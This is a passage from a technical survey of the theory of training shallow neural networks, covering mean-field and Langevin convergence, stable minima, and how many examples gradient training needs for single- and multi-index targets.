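A convex problem usually has an efficient algorithm. Here the natural candidate is the conditional gradient method, which builds the network one neuron at a time. Let rᵢ be the current residual at the i-th example. Each round finds the neuron that maximises

|Σ rᵢ · max(w·Xᵢ − s, 0)|

and moves the current function a small way towards V times that neuron, with the appropriate sign. After t rounds, the training error is within order V²/t of its minimum. For V = 1, an accuracy of 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand rounds.

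The maximisation within each round is the difficult step. For neurons with a hard threshold, Bach derives its hardness from a theorem by Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, who showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some halfspace classifies almost perfectly from data on which every halfspace does little better than random guessing. It is therefore NP-hard even to find a neuron within a constant factor of the best, which would have been enough to preserve the risk bounds. A reduction extends this result to the ReLU.

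Bach tried to get around this by enlarging the set of neurons until the maximisation becomes a semidefinite programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. To keep the risk bounds, the enlarged set's ability to fit pure noise must be at most of order n^(−1/2). The relaxations Bach found did not achieve this, and the available guarantee was only about n^(−1/d), as for general functions of smoothness 1. Bach also considered drawing many neurons at random and optimising only their output weights under the same norm, but this generally requires a number of neurons exponential in d. Bach left open whether any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both n and d keeps the bounds.

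If d is fixed, however, the maximisation takes polynomial time. One can try every way a hyperplane can divide the n points, as in Raman Arora and colleagues' algorithm for exact training. Each division determines which examples activate the neuron, so the sum is linear in w and s, and its maximum is easy to compute. The conditional gradient method adds one neuron at a time, so each round has only about n^d divisions to try, however many neurons the network needs. Since n rounds are more than enough, an algorithm polynomial in n reaches the optimal rate for this class, up to logarithmic factors. But with ten inputs and 1,000 examples, each round would try about 5 × 10^23 divisions. Gradient descent doesn't make this search, so its success needs a separate proof.

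### The mean-field limit

If the network's output is scaled by 1/m instead of the kernel regime's 1/√m, the distance each neuron moves does not shrink as the width m grows. As m tends to infinity, we can describe the network by the distribution of its neurons. Each neuron then moves down the gradient of a function whose value at any point is the rate at which the training error changes as mass is added there. This function changes as the neurons move.

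The training error is convex along mixtures of two distributions of neurons, but gradient descent does not follow mixtures. As *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) points out, mixing may require neurons to disappear in one place and reappear in another, whereas gradient descent moves them continuously. A neuron can therefore stay in one valley of the landscape even if a much deeper valley lies elsewhere.

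In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach found conditions under which this does not prevent success. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, restate and extend their theorem. It makes four main assumptions:

- The network has infinitely many neurons, and training takes infinitely small steps.
- The starting distribution has some mass near every possible neuron.
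- The activation function is positively homogeneous, like the ReLU, or it is bounded and the network has a single output. Some technical conditions also apply.
- The distribution of neurons converges as training continues.

The limit is then a global minimum.

The proof shows by contradiction that the limit must be a global minimum. If it were not, then by convexity adding some neuron would lower the training error. Around this neuron there is a region in which output weights keep growing. Because the starting distribution covers everything, some of its mass always enters this region. The output weights of those neurons would then grow without bound, which contradicts convergence.

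The original theorem also allows a penalty on the weights. With weight decay, the global minimiser is essentially Parhi and Nowak's estimator. Under the theorem's technical conditions, an infinitely wide network therefore has near-optimal risk if training converges. Without a penalty, a global minimiser of the training error fits the noise.

The theorem assumes convergence without bounding its speed, so it gives no training time. It also doesn't specify how many neurons are needed. A finite network needs at least one neuron in the region from which the weights grow, and this region may be tiny. If it contains only directions within 30 degrees of a certain one, about one random direction in 3,500 qualifies with ten inputs, and about one in 10^31 with a hundred inputs.

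Petit and colleagues proved that, over any fixed training time, a network with enough neurons stays close to the infinite-width limit. The number of neurons needed may depend on the training time, which the theorem does not provide. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) is about controlling the difference between the finite network and its limit at all times at once. Petit and colleagues also extended the convergence theorem to Gaussian starting weights, to smooth activation functions such as GELU, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. They still assume convergence in all these cases, and they call a general theory of global training for finite nonlinear networks elusive.

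### Noise and the cost of convergence

Adding Gaussian noise to the weights at every step makes it possible to prove convergence instead of assuming it. The infinite-width version of noisy gradient descent with weight decay is called mean-field Langevin dynamics. It decreases the quantity

training error + weight penalty − T · entropy.

The temperature T is the strength of the noise, and the entropy measures how widely the neurons spread. The entropy makes the objective strictly convex, so it has only one minimiser. In 2018, Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen proved that, for squared error, the distribution of neurons converges to this minimiser. They also bounded the difference between finite and infinite networks in terms of the width and the training time.

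In 2022 Atsushi Nitanda, Denny Wu and Taiji Suzuki, and separately Chizat, proved that the distance to the minimum shrinks like e^(−2αTt). The number α comes from a log-Sobolev inequality. As *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) defines it, a distribution μ satisfies this inequality with constant α if

KL(ρ‖μ) ≤ I(ρ‖μ)/(2α) for every distribution ρ that has a density with respect to μ.

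KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far ρ is from μ, and I is the average squared slope of the logarithm of their density ratio. If μ has two peaks with a deep gap between them, α is very small, because noise rarely carries a neuron across the gap.

For mean-field training, the relevant μ has a density proportional to e^(−height/T), where the height includes the weight penalty. The standard lower bound on α comes from the Holley–Stroock criterion, under which multiplying a density by e^H reduces α by at most a factor of e^(range of H). If the height without the penalty varies by one, H has a range of 1/T, so this factor is about 22,000 at T = 0.1 and about 3 × 10^43 at T = 0.01. The guaranteed training time grows by the same factor.

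The temperature T must be low, because the entropy term keeps the neurons away from the directions that fit the target. Concentrating neurons in d dimensions adds about T·d to the objective, ignoring logarithmic factors. Keeping this increase below ε requires T to be about ε/d, which makes the bound on training time exponential in d/ε. For a fixed error, the bound is exponential in the dimension. If d is fixed and the risk falls like n^(−1/2), the bound is exponential in √n, or about e^1000 for a million examples. The general argument therefore doesn't show that the method is efficient, even for constant d.

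The best-known application has the same cost. In 2023 Suzuki, Wu, Kazusato Oko and Nitanda studied sparse parities, which are products of k unknown inputs out of d, like the target in Ganguli and Constantinescu's last experiment. They proved that mean-field Langevin dynamics learns them from a number of examples proportional to d, whatever the fixed number k. Here is how the methods compare for a fixed error, leaving out constants:

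| Method | Examples | Neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | d^k | – | Polynomial in the number of examples |
| Mean-field Langevin dynamics | d | Exponential in d | Exponential in d |
| Trying every set of k inputs | k log d | – | About d^k |

For k = 4 and d = 30, the last method has 27,405 sets to try, while e^30 is about 10^13. The theorem shows that moving the hidden weights reduces the data needed, but its bound on computation is far above what a simple search requires.

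Suzuki and Shunta Akiyama had obtained a similar advantage for regression in 2021. Their target is a network, and their estimator is a moderately overparameterised network trained by noisy gradient descent with a ridge penalty. The estimator's excess risk falls faster than 1/√n, and in high dimensions its worst-case rate is better than that of any linear estimator. The bound also contains a term for unfinished training. This term decays exponentially with time, but the decay rate can be exponentially small in the inverse temperature.

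### Polynomial width with moving weights

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (October 2026) proved convergence for noisy training without a log-Sobolev constant in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They study networks of fixed depth with a smooth activation function, which must be bounded in the last hidden layer. Training runs in continuous time with weight decay and constant noise. The expected training error decays exponentially to a positive floor, at a speed that does not depend on the temperature.

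Tsipory and colleagues' main tool is an inequality modelled on the second law of thermodynamics. Roughly, an event that is extremely unlikely under the random starting weights remains unlikely at every later time, even though individual weights may move far. They apply this to the event that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix is too small. The matrix may change a great deal during training, but with high probability its smallest eigenvalue stays large enough to make the training error fall. In their experiments, the gradients of the network's outputs moved away from their starting values, so training left the kernel regime.

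Up to logarithms, and assuming initial outputs of order one, the theorem requires an inverse temperature 1/T of at least order n/λ and a width of at least order n/(λT). Here λ measures how well the first layer separates the training inputs. It stays above a constant for inputs uniform on a sphere if n is polynomial in d. The width must then be at least of order n², or a million neurons per layer for 1,000 examples, and a lower floor requires more neurons.

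This makes the width polynomial while letting the hidden weights move. But the result bounds only the training error and holds for arbitrary bounded responses, like the convergence theorems for the kernel regime. Tsipory and colleagues also prove that the training error of two-layer networks converges to zero if the noise in the training eventually stops.

In 2023, Arvind Mahankali and colleagues proved that networks in the mean-field scaling can beat kernel methods with polynomial width, samples and time, but only for particular targets with one hidden direction.

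### Minima that survive large steps

Another line of work studies which minima gradient descent can converge to. Near a minimum with curvature c along some direction, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηc. If c is larger than 2/η, the distance grows. Gradient descent can therefore settle only at stable minima, where the largest curvature of the training error is at most 2/η, so a larger step size restricts it to flatter minima.

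Dan Qiao and colleagues proved in 2024 that, with one input variable, the risk of a two-layer ReLU network at a stable minimum falls like n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, on any interval strictly inside the range of the data. This is the optimal rate for functions whose slope has bounded variation. The result requires no penalty, and the network may have more weights than examples.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, showed that this does not carry over to several inputs. For inputs in the unit ball, flatness limits a weighted version of the variation norm:

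Σ |aⱼ| · g(wⱼ, sⱼ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + 2 · (root-mean-square training residual).

The weight g is small for neurons that few examples activate. If the inputs are uniform in the ball, g behaves like (1 − |s|)^(d+2). For a neuron active only where w·x exceeds 0.9, this expression is 0.001 in one dimension and 10^(−12) in ten. Flatness therefore hardly restricts neurons near the boundary of the ball, and the number of separate boundary regions they can occupy grows exponentially with d.

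Liang and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. No method can learn the functions with a bounded weighted norm faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), for d of at least two. For stable minima they proved an upper bound of

n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)),

up to logarithms, on the squared error at the training inputs. With ten inputs and a million examples, the lower bound is 0.08 and the upper bound 0.5, without constants. The rate for exact minimisation with weight decay is 0.0004, though over the smaller class with bounded ordinary variation norm. Even for one input, the guarantee over the full range of the data is only n^(−4/11), because the network can behave badly near the ends.

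The upper bound also assumes that the network fits each response at least as closely as the regression function does. Some noise values in a large sample are close to zero, so the network must fit those responses almost exactly. Liang and colleagues consider this assumption mild for overparameterised networks, but the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches such a fit.

The experiments show the same weakness on an easy target, a linear function with noise of variance one. With 32 to 512 examples, the error of plain gradient descent fell roughly as n^(−0.1) in five dimensions. With weight decay, the exponent stayed above 0.5 in magnitude.

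One experiment in ten dimensions used 2,048 neurons, 512 training examples, a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay. Each neuron ended up active on at most about a tenth of the data but kept large weights, an effect called neural shattering. The mean squared error was 1.105, about the noise variance, so the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. The linear target has a mean square of 1/12, or about 0.083, so predicting zero everywhere would have been far more accurate than the network trained without weight decay. The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so they do not separate the effects of the two.

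### Missing the global minimum

A network can also predict well because training stops far above the global minimum of the training loss. Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion proved this in 2025 for two-layer ReLU networks trained from very small weights, when the regression function is linear and the responses are noisy. The networks have enough neurons to fit every response exactly.

While the weights are small, the neurons change direction much faster than they grow. If the sample is large enough relative to the dimension, they line up with two directions before the network fits the data in detail. From then on the network behaves like one with two neurons, and training ends close to least-squares linear fits of the data. The training error stays near the noise variance, although other weights would give the same network zero training error.

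With ten inputs, 10,000 examples and noise of variance one, the optimisation error is therefore about one, while the risk is of order d/n, or 0.001. In Schmidt-Hieber's sparse class, such a small risk would be impossible with an optimisation error that large.

The same alignment can be harmful when the target depends on more directions than the neurons retain. For example, a network whose neurons have merged into two directions cannot represent a sum of many different ridge functions. In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found that two-layer ReLU networks can have poor local minima even when the target is a network of the same size, the inputs are Gaussian and the responses are noiseless. For the linear targets in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, ordinary least squares reaches the same order of risk by solving one system of d linear equations.

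## Targets with one hidden direction

For general targets, theorems about networks whose hidden weights move either leave the training time open or bound it by an exponential. For ridge functions, theorists can follow the weights step by step and count the examples that training needs. Statisticians call such a target a single-index model. It has the form

f₀(x) = h(θ·x),

where the direction θ has length one and the link h is a function of one variable.

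Ghorbani and colleagues trained networks on two targets of this form, with the links

h₁(z) = tanh(z)/0.628,

h₂(z) = (tanh(z) − 3.422 · tanh³(z) + 2.551 · tanh⁵(z))/0.1275.

The 500 inputs were independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, and the responses contained no noise. The ReLU networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They were trained by stochastic gradient descent, with 150 passes over 75,000 to 250,000 training examples. The networks learned h₁ even from little data, but had difficulty learning h₂ at every depth.

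Schmidt-Hieber's theorem gives the same rate for both targets. Both links have derivatives of every order, so the exact minimiser should reach a risk of nearly (log n)²/n. At 250,000 examples this is about 0.0006, whereas predicting zero gives a risk of about one. A hundred ReLU neurons that all point along θ can approximate h₂ closely, so the networks were large enough, but training did not find such a network.

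In the *Rejoinder*, Schmidt-Hieber said the contradiction with the theory was only apparent, and pointed out that the responses had no noise and the networks had at most three hidden layers. But neither point explains why the same training succeeded on h₁.

### The signal at a random start

The explanation starts from the Hermite polynomials. There is one for each degree, and the first few are

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, He₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

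If z has a standard normal distribution, the average of Heᵢ(z)·Heⱼ(z) is one for i = j and zero otherwise. Every link h with a finite mean square has an expansion h = Σ cⱼHeⱼ. Its information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 with cⱼ ≠ 0. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that k governs how many examples one pass of training needs.

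The ReLU, the logistic function and tanh have information exponent 1, while z² and |z| have information exponent 2. A small change to a link can change its exponent. For example, subtracting 3z from z³ raises the exponent from 1 to 3. The function h₂ is odd, so its coefficients of even degree vanish. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the numbers 3.422 and 2.551 so that c₁ and c₃ also vanish, which gives h₂ information exponent 5.

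To see the effect on training, take a single neuron h(w·x) that already has the right link, with w of length one and normal inputs. Let ρ = w·θ be its overlap with the hidden direction. The average of Heᵢ(w·x)·Heⱼ(θ·x) is ρ^j for i = j and zero otherwise, so the expected squared error is

2 · Σ cⱼ²(1 − ρ^j) + noise variance.

Its slope in ρ is −2 · Σ j·cⱼ²·ρ^(j−1). Close to ρ = 0 the lowest power dominates, and the slope is about −2k·c_k²·ρ^(k−1).

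A random direction in d dimensions has ρ² equal to 1/d on average, so its overlap is of order d^(−1/2). The signal that pulls the neuron towards θ is therefore of order

d^(−(k−1)/2).

For k = 1 the signal does not depend on the dimension. For k = 5 and d = 500 it is of order 500^(−2), or 0.000004. Restarting a stuck run, as Schmidt-Hieber suggested, does not help here, because practically all random starts are equally bad. The chance that a random direction in 500 dimensions has an overlap above 0.5 is less than one in 10^31.

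If the neuron's activation function differs from h, each cⱼ² becomes cⱼ·aⱼ, where the aⱼ are the activation function's Hermite coefficients. A product with the wrong sign pushes the neuron away from θ. A ReLU neuron with zero shift has a₅ = 0, because max(z, 0) equals z/2 plus the even function |z|/2. It therefore gets no signal from h₂ at this order until its shift changes.

### One pass over the data

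Ben Arous and colleagues analysed stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and rescales w to length one after every step. Near the start, a step of size η changes the overlap roughly as follows:

ρ → ρ + η·C·ρ^(k−1) + η·noise.

Without the noise, and for k of at least 3, the overlap needs about d^((k−2)/2)/η steps to grow from d^(−1/2) to a constant. Over T steps the noise adds up to about η√T. If this is not to drown the initial overlap of d^(−1/2), the step size can be at most 1/√(dT). Inserting this value gives

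T = d^((k−2)/2) · √(dT), and hence T = d^(k−1).

Each step uses a fresh example, so the number of examples equals the number of steps. The theorem confirms the calculation. For k ≥ 3, order d^(k−1) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and with fewer the overlap stays near zero. The number needed is of order d for k = 1 and of order d log d for k = 2.

Once the overlap reaches a fixed value, training needs only about d more examples, whatever the link. Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated this with d = 3,000 and the link z³ − 3z. They ran training on 90 million examples from a random start, and almost all the data it needed went into reaching a noticeable overlap. A run on 1.5 million examples that started with an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly.

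For h₂ with d = 500, the formula d^(k−1) gives about 6 × 10^10 examples. The constants increase this number further, because the fifth-degree term accounts for only about 4% of the variance of h₂. The largest training run of Ghorbani and colleagues processed 37.5 million examples, even counting repetitions.

The analysis by Ben Arous and colleagues depends on rescaling w. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent without this rescaling also needs roughly d^(k−1) steps.

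*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) extracts more from the same correlations by averaging the loss over a neighbourhood of w before taking each gradient. This strengthens the signal relative to the noise and reduces the number of examples needed to order d^(k/2), or about 6 × 10^6 for h₂. No efficient method that uses only correlations between the response and functions of the input can do substantially better, if we treat the errors that the lower bound allows as ordinary sampling error. Two targets with random directions have a correlation of order d^(−k/2). An average over n examples has a squared error of order 1/n, and until this falls below d^(−k/2), averages cannot separate most of the possible targets.

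Kernel methods need order d^q examples for a polynomial link of degree q, as they do for products of q inputs, even if the link's information exponent is only 1.

All these counts assume normal inputs, but the experiment's inputs were uniform on a cube. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can find the direction for some other input distributions when the link is known. On the cube, θ·x is only approximately normal, so h₂ has a small linear component of order 1/d. Expanding the distribution of θ·x to first order shows that this component is at most about 0.003 for a typical direction in 500 dimensions. A method that relied on this component alone would need more than 40 million examples. The count of 6 × 10^10 therefore does not apply to the cube, but 250,000 examples are still far too few for a method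 based on such correlations.

### Using an example twice

In the gradient of the squared error on a fresh example, the response Y appears only as a multiplier of a function of x, so training in one pass depends on correlations between Y and functions of x. A method that first replaces Y with a transformed response T(Y) may find a much stronger signal.

For example, the link z³ − 3z has information exponent 3. Its square has a correlation of 36 with z² − 1, so squaring the responses lowers the exponent to 2. Its cube has a correlation of 324 with z, so cubing the responses lowers the exponent to 1. After cubing, the signal at a random start no longer shrinks with the dimension.

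Yatin Dandi and colleagues observed in 2024 that gradient descent makes such transformations by itself when it takes two steps on the same data. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0. Keeping only the part of the gradient that contains the response, and absorbing constant factors into η, the two steps give

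w₁ = η·σ′(0)·Y·x,

w₂ = w₁ + η·Y·σ′(η·σ′(0)·‖x‖²·Y)·x.

After the first step, the weights depend on the response Y, so Y also appears inside σ′ in the second step. Expanding σ′ in powers then produces terms with Y²x, Y³x and so on, even though the loss is still the squared error. These terms are large enough to matter if η‖x‖² is of order one, which means the step size η is of order 1/d.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, defined the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent obtainable by replacing the response Y with T(Y), where T is any function for which T(Y) has a finite mean square. T can leave Y unchanged, so k* is never larger than k.

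For polynomial links, k* is at most 2. A nonconstant polynomial grows without limit in absolute value as z moves away from zero in either direction. Let T(Y) be 1 if |Y| exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is high enough, T(Y) = 1 only when z² > 1. The average of T(Y)·(z² − 1) is then positive, so the transformed link has a nonzero coefficient of degree two.

Whether k* is 1 or 2 depends on symmetry. An even link has the same value at z and −z, so no function of the response can correlate with z, and k* = 2. If a polynomial link is not even, some high threshold on Y selects positive and negative values of z with unequal weight, so the thresholded response correlates with z, and k* = 1.

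### The failed link again

The link h₂ is not a polynomial, but a threshold works for it too. For negative z, h₂(z) is at most about 0.956. For positive z, it climbs to 1.70 near z = 0.35, dips below zero, and then approaches 1.01 for large z. A response above 0.96 therefore means that θ·x is positive, so the generative exponent of h₂ is 1.

A simple way to estimate θ is therefore to average all the inputs whose response exceeds 0.96. With normal inputs, about 17% of the examples meet this condition, and their mean projection onto θ is 0.36. In the other 499 directions, the average contains only random error. The resulting vector has an overlap with θ of about 0.88 with 75,000 examples and about 0.96 with 250,000. These figures should be nearly the same for inputs on the cube, because θ·x is very close to normal there. The training data in the experiment therefore contained enough information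 for an elementary method to estimate θ.

Lee and colleagues proved that modified network training can also succeed with about this little data. Their two-layer network has neurons with randomised activation functions. Training takes two steps on each batch, moves the hidden weights part of the way towards the result of those steps, and then draws a new batch. Once some neurons point along θ, a second phase fits the output weights on fresh data, with a penalty on the squares of those weights.

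For every polynomial link, the number of examples and the running time needed for a small error are of order d, up to powers of log d. The constant grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. No method can succeed with fewer than order d examples, because θ has d unknown coordinates. For other links, including h₂, a similar theorem gives order d^(k*−1) examples, or order d if k* = 1. That theorem requires an activation function chosen to suit the link, but the link is unknown in practice.

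The experiment used every example 150 times and still failed, so reuse alone is not enough. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) shows that reuse lowers the number of examples needed for polynomials to order d only with suitable hyperparameters, and that otherwise the information exponent governs training again. In the two-step formula, cubing the responses of h₂ is enough to create a correlation with z of about 0.27, but the Y³ term is multiplied by (η‖x‖²)², which depends on the step size η. In the experiment ‖x‖² was about 500, so this factor would be about 1 at a step size of 1/500 but only 0.0001 at 1/50,000. Too small a step size could therefore explain the failure, but Ghorbani and colleagues did not report the one they used.

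Reusing examples can also help more ordinary training. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on a multiple of z³ − 3z, using a step size of 1/d. The network reached a low error with roughly d examples when gradient descent took 16,384 steps on one fixed batch. With a fresh batch at every step, it failed to find the direction even with more than d² examples.

Reusing examples can also help where no transformation lowers the exponent. The link z² is even, so it keeps k* = 2 after any transformation, and one pass needs order d log d examples. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that gradient descent on the whole data set can succeed with fewer.

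### Links that stay hard

For links with k* above 2, efficient algorithms need more examples to find θ than an algorithm with unlimited computation would. Trying all directions on a fine grid needs only order d examples but takes exponential time. Damian and colleagues proved that every statistical-query algorithm with polynomially many queries needs order d^(k*/2) examples, under the usual translation of query errors into sample sizes. They derived the same threshold for all polynomial-time algorithms from the low-degree conjecture that polynomials of moderate degree detect hidden structure as well as any efficient method.

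An example with k* = 4 is

h(z) = z² · e^(−z²).

Almost every possible response Y comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given Y, each value has a probability inversely proportional to its distance from 1. The two values therefore contribute equal and opposite amounts to the average of z² − 1 given Y, which is exactly zero. This means no transformation of Y is correlated with z² − 1. Because the link is even, none is correlated with z or z³ − 3z either, so the first usable signal has degree four.

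Damian and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that attains d^(k*/2). For even k*, it transforms the responses, combines them with the inputs into a d × d matrix, takes the leading eigenvector as a first estimate of θ, and then refines this estimate. Here are the numbers of examples for d = 500, without constants and logarithms:

| Link | k | k* | One pass of gradient training | Two steps per batch (Lee and colleagues) | Best efficient method |
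|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | 5 | 1 | 6 × 10^10 | 500 | 500 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 250,000 | 500 | 500 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.25 × 10^8 | 500 | 500 |
| z²·e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1.25 × 10^8 | 1.25 × 10^8 | 250,000 |

In the last row, reusing the batch doesn't help, and the network needs 500 times as many examples as the best efficient method. That method needs 500 times as many examples as a search over all directions.

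The bound d^(k*/2) has exceptions when the responses contain no noise. For certain periodic links, algorithms based on lattice reduction find θ from far fewer examples by exploiting exact arithmetic relations, which even slight noise destroys. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that when noise is strong, efficient methods may need far more data than the information limit, even for links in the favourable class, where k* predicts no such gap.

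### The rate for an unknown link

In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider the study of single-index models with neural networks essentially complete, and extend the theory to targets with several hidden directions. Their assessment applies to reaching a small error as d grows. When d is fixed and n grows, the search for θ affects only the constants, and the remaining question is how fast the network learns the link function.

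*Optimal rates and adaptation in the single-index model using aggregation* proves that, for a link of smoothness b, an estimator can reach the one-dimensional rate n^(−2b/(2b+1)) even when the direction and the link are unknown. This answered a question Stone had left open in 1982. An older result obtained this rate by fitting the direction and the link jointly by least squares, but *Conditional regression for single-index models* (2020) points out that it came without an algorithm one could run.

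There is nevertheless a simple efficient method when the direction θ can be found efficiently. It uses half of the data to estimate θ, projects the other half onto the estimate, and fits local polynomials in one variable. The algorithm of Damian and colleagues finds θ with a squared error of order d/n once n is large enough. If the slope of the link is bounded, this error adds a term of order d/n to the risk. That term eventually becomes smaller than n^(−2b/(2b+1)), but for b = 2 and d = 500 this takes more than d⁵, or about 3 × 10^13, examples. Computation is therefore not an obstacle to reaching the optimal exponent of n here, but it is uncertain whether gradient training of a network reaches it.

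Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks* (2022), proved a rate for training both the direction and the link. All neurons in their network share one direction w, and differ only in a random sign and a random shift, both of which stay fixed:

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σ aⱼ · max(±w·x − sⱼ, 0).

Gradient descent with infinitely small steps first moves only w, then w and the output weights together. Afterwards, ridge regression on n′ fresh examples fits the output weights again. For a normal input distribution and links with suitably bounded second derivatives, the risk is at most of order

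max(d/n, d⁴/n²) + n′^(−e),

up to logarithms, provided that n is at least of order d^k and d^((k+3)/2). The theorem holds with a probability of only about one half over the random start. The exponent e depends on the spread of the shifts and is always below 1/4, whereas the minimax exponent for a link of smoothness 2 is 4/5. With a million fresh examples, n′^(−1/4) is 0.03 and n′^(−4/5) is 0.000016.

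Without the final ridge regression, the guarantee is much weaker, because the penalty must stay large enough for w to escape its random start, and that is far larger than fitting the link requires. The exponent is then below 1/16, and even n^(−1/16) is still 0.42 at a million examples.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not reach the one-dimensional rate either. For a polynomial link and a target error ε, it requires a number of examples of order

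max(d/ε², 1/ε⁸),

up to logarithms. For fixed d and small ε the second term dominates, so the guaranteed risk falls like n^(−1/8), or like n^(−1/4) if one uses the paper's sharper bound of ε² for the risk. A polynomial of known degree has a fixed number of coefficients, so a method designed for it can reach the rate 1/n.

The slow exponents probably come from the proofs. In the analysis of Bietti and colleagues, e is small because the projections θ·x are unbounded, so the network must represent the link far from zero, where there are few random shifts and the output weights must be very large. If the projections stayed in a bounded interval and the shifts covered it evenly, the last stage would be kernel regression in one variable. The kernel's function space would consist of functions with a square-integrable second derivative, and the kernel's eigenvalues would decay like i^(−4). In the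 notation of the kernel theorems, b = 1/2 and g = 1/4, which gives the rate n^(−4/5).

Normal inputs should worsen the rate only by logarithmic factors. All but a negligible share of n normal projections lie within a few multiples of √(log n) of zero, so one could spread the shifts evenly over that range. For links with a bounded second derivative, this change to the last stage should bring the bound of Bietti and colleagues to order d/n + n′^(−4/5), up to logarithms, provided n is also at least of order d³. The network would still have a single direction built into its design, and training would still handle the direction and the link in separate stages.

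## Targets with several hidden directions or many layers

When a target depends on several hidden directions, the hidden weights of a network must cover all of them. A multi-index model has the form

f₀(x) = g(θ₁·x, …, θᵣ·x),

where the r directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the link g is a function of r variables. It belongs to the compositional class as a linear map followed by g. If g has smoothness b, the minimax rate for fixed d is n^(−2b/(2b+r)).

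### Power iteration in the hidden layer

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for polynomial links of fixed degree and standard normal inputs, a two-layer network can learn such a target from about d examples in about d² time. As with a single direction, every method needs at least order d examples, and just reading them takes about d² operations.

Training has two stages. At the start, the weight vectors are tiny, and the output weights are +1 or −1 in pairs that cancel, so the network computes zero. The activation function is flat at zero and behaves like z²/2 nearby. The gradient for a neuron with weights w is then approximately plus or minus Mw, with the matrix

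M = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ · XᵢXᵢᵀ.

The number sᵢ is the slope of the loss at a prediction of zero, which is proportional to −Yᵢ for squared error. If weight decay cancels the old weights, each gradient step replaces w by a multiple of Mw. Repeating this step with the same M is power iteration, a standard way to find the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

With unlimited data, M would have at most r nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors would lie in the space spanned by the hidden directions. For the target x₁² + ½x₂², minus its mean, M would have two nonzero eigenvalues, one twice as large as the other. A finite sample adds random eigenvalues of order √(d/n) in all the remaining directions. This matters because a random start lies almost entirely in those directions, and its component along any one hidden direction is only about 1/√d of its length.

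Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and scale the largest to one. After T steps, the component along the weakest hidden direction is about κ^(−T)/√d, and the noise is about (d/n)^(T/2). The signal exceeds the noise if

n ≥ κ² · d^(1+1/T).

A single step therefore needs about d² examples, and further steps reduce this number. But every step also shrinks the weakest direction relative to the strongest. Because the eigenvectors of M are slightly tilted, about 1/√n of the strongest direction leaks into the weakest. To keep the weakest direction visible, n must be at least of order d · κ^(2T) · T² · log d. For d = 10,000 and κ = 2, with other constants set to one, the two conditions are:

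| Steps | Examples to suppress the noise | Examples to keep the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^6 |
| 3 | 9 × 10^5 | 5 × 10^7 |
| 4 | 4 × 10^5 | 4 × 10^8 |

Two steps are best here. The best number of steps grows like √(log d), and "about d examples" means d times a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of d. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, this factor is about 160 at d = 10,000.

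In the second stage, the algorithm draws new shifts for the neurons and trains only the output weights, on fresh examples. This problem is convex, and its difficulty now depends on d only through slowly growing factors, because the neurons lie close to the hidden subspace and cover all of it.

The theorem requires noiseless responses, and M must have r nonzero eigenvalues in the limit of unlimited data. Whether M meets this condition can depend on the loss function. For the target He₄(x₁) + He₄(x₂), M tends to zero under squared error because a degree-four Hermite polynomial is uncorrelated with every quadratic. The Huber loss grows only linearly for large errors, which limits the influence of large responses. This acts like a transformation of the responses and brings both directions into M. The same effect separates the generative exponent from the information exponent.

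Zhang and colleagues state their main result as an error that tends to zero as d grows. For suitable activation functions, the detailed bound also contains the sample size and the width m:

κ^(4pT) · (log d)^(4p+1) · (1/√m + 1/√n),

where p is the degree of the polynomial. At fixed d, the guaranteed risk therefore falls like n^(−1/2) if the width grows in proportion to n. This is slower than the rate 1/n, which is possible for polynomials of known degree even with noise. The factor in front is also large. With p = 2 and two steps in the example above, the bound falls below one only at about 10^27 examples.

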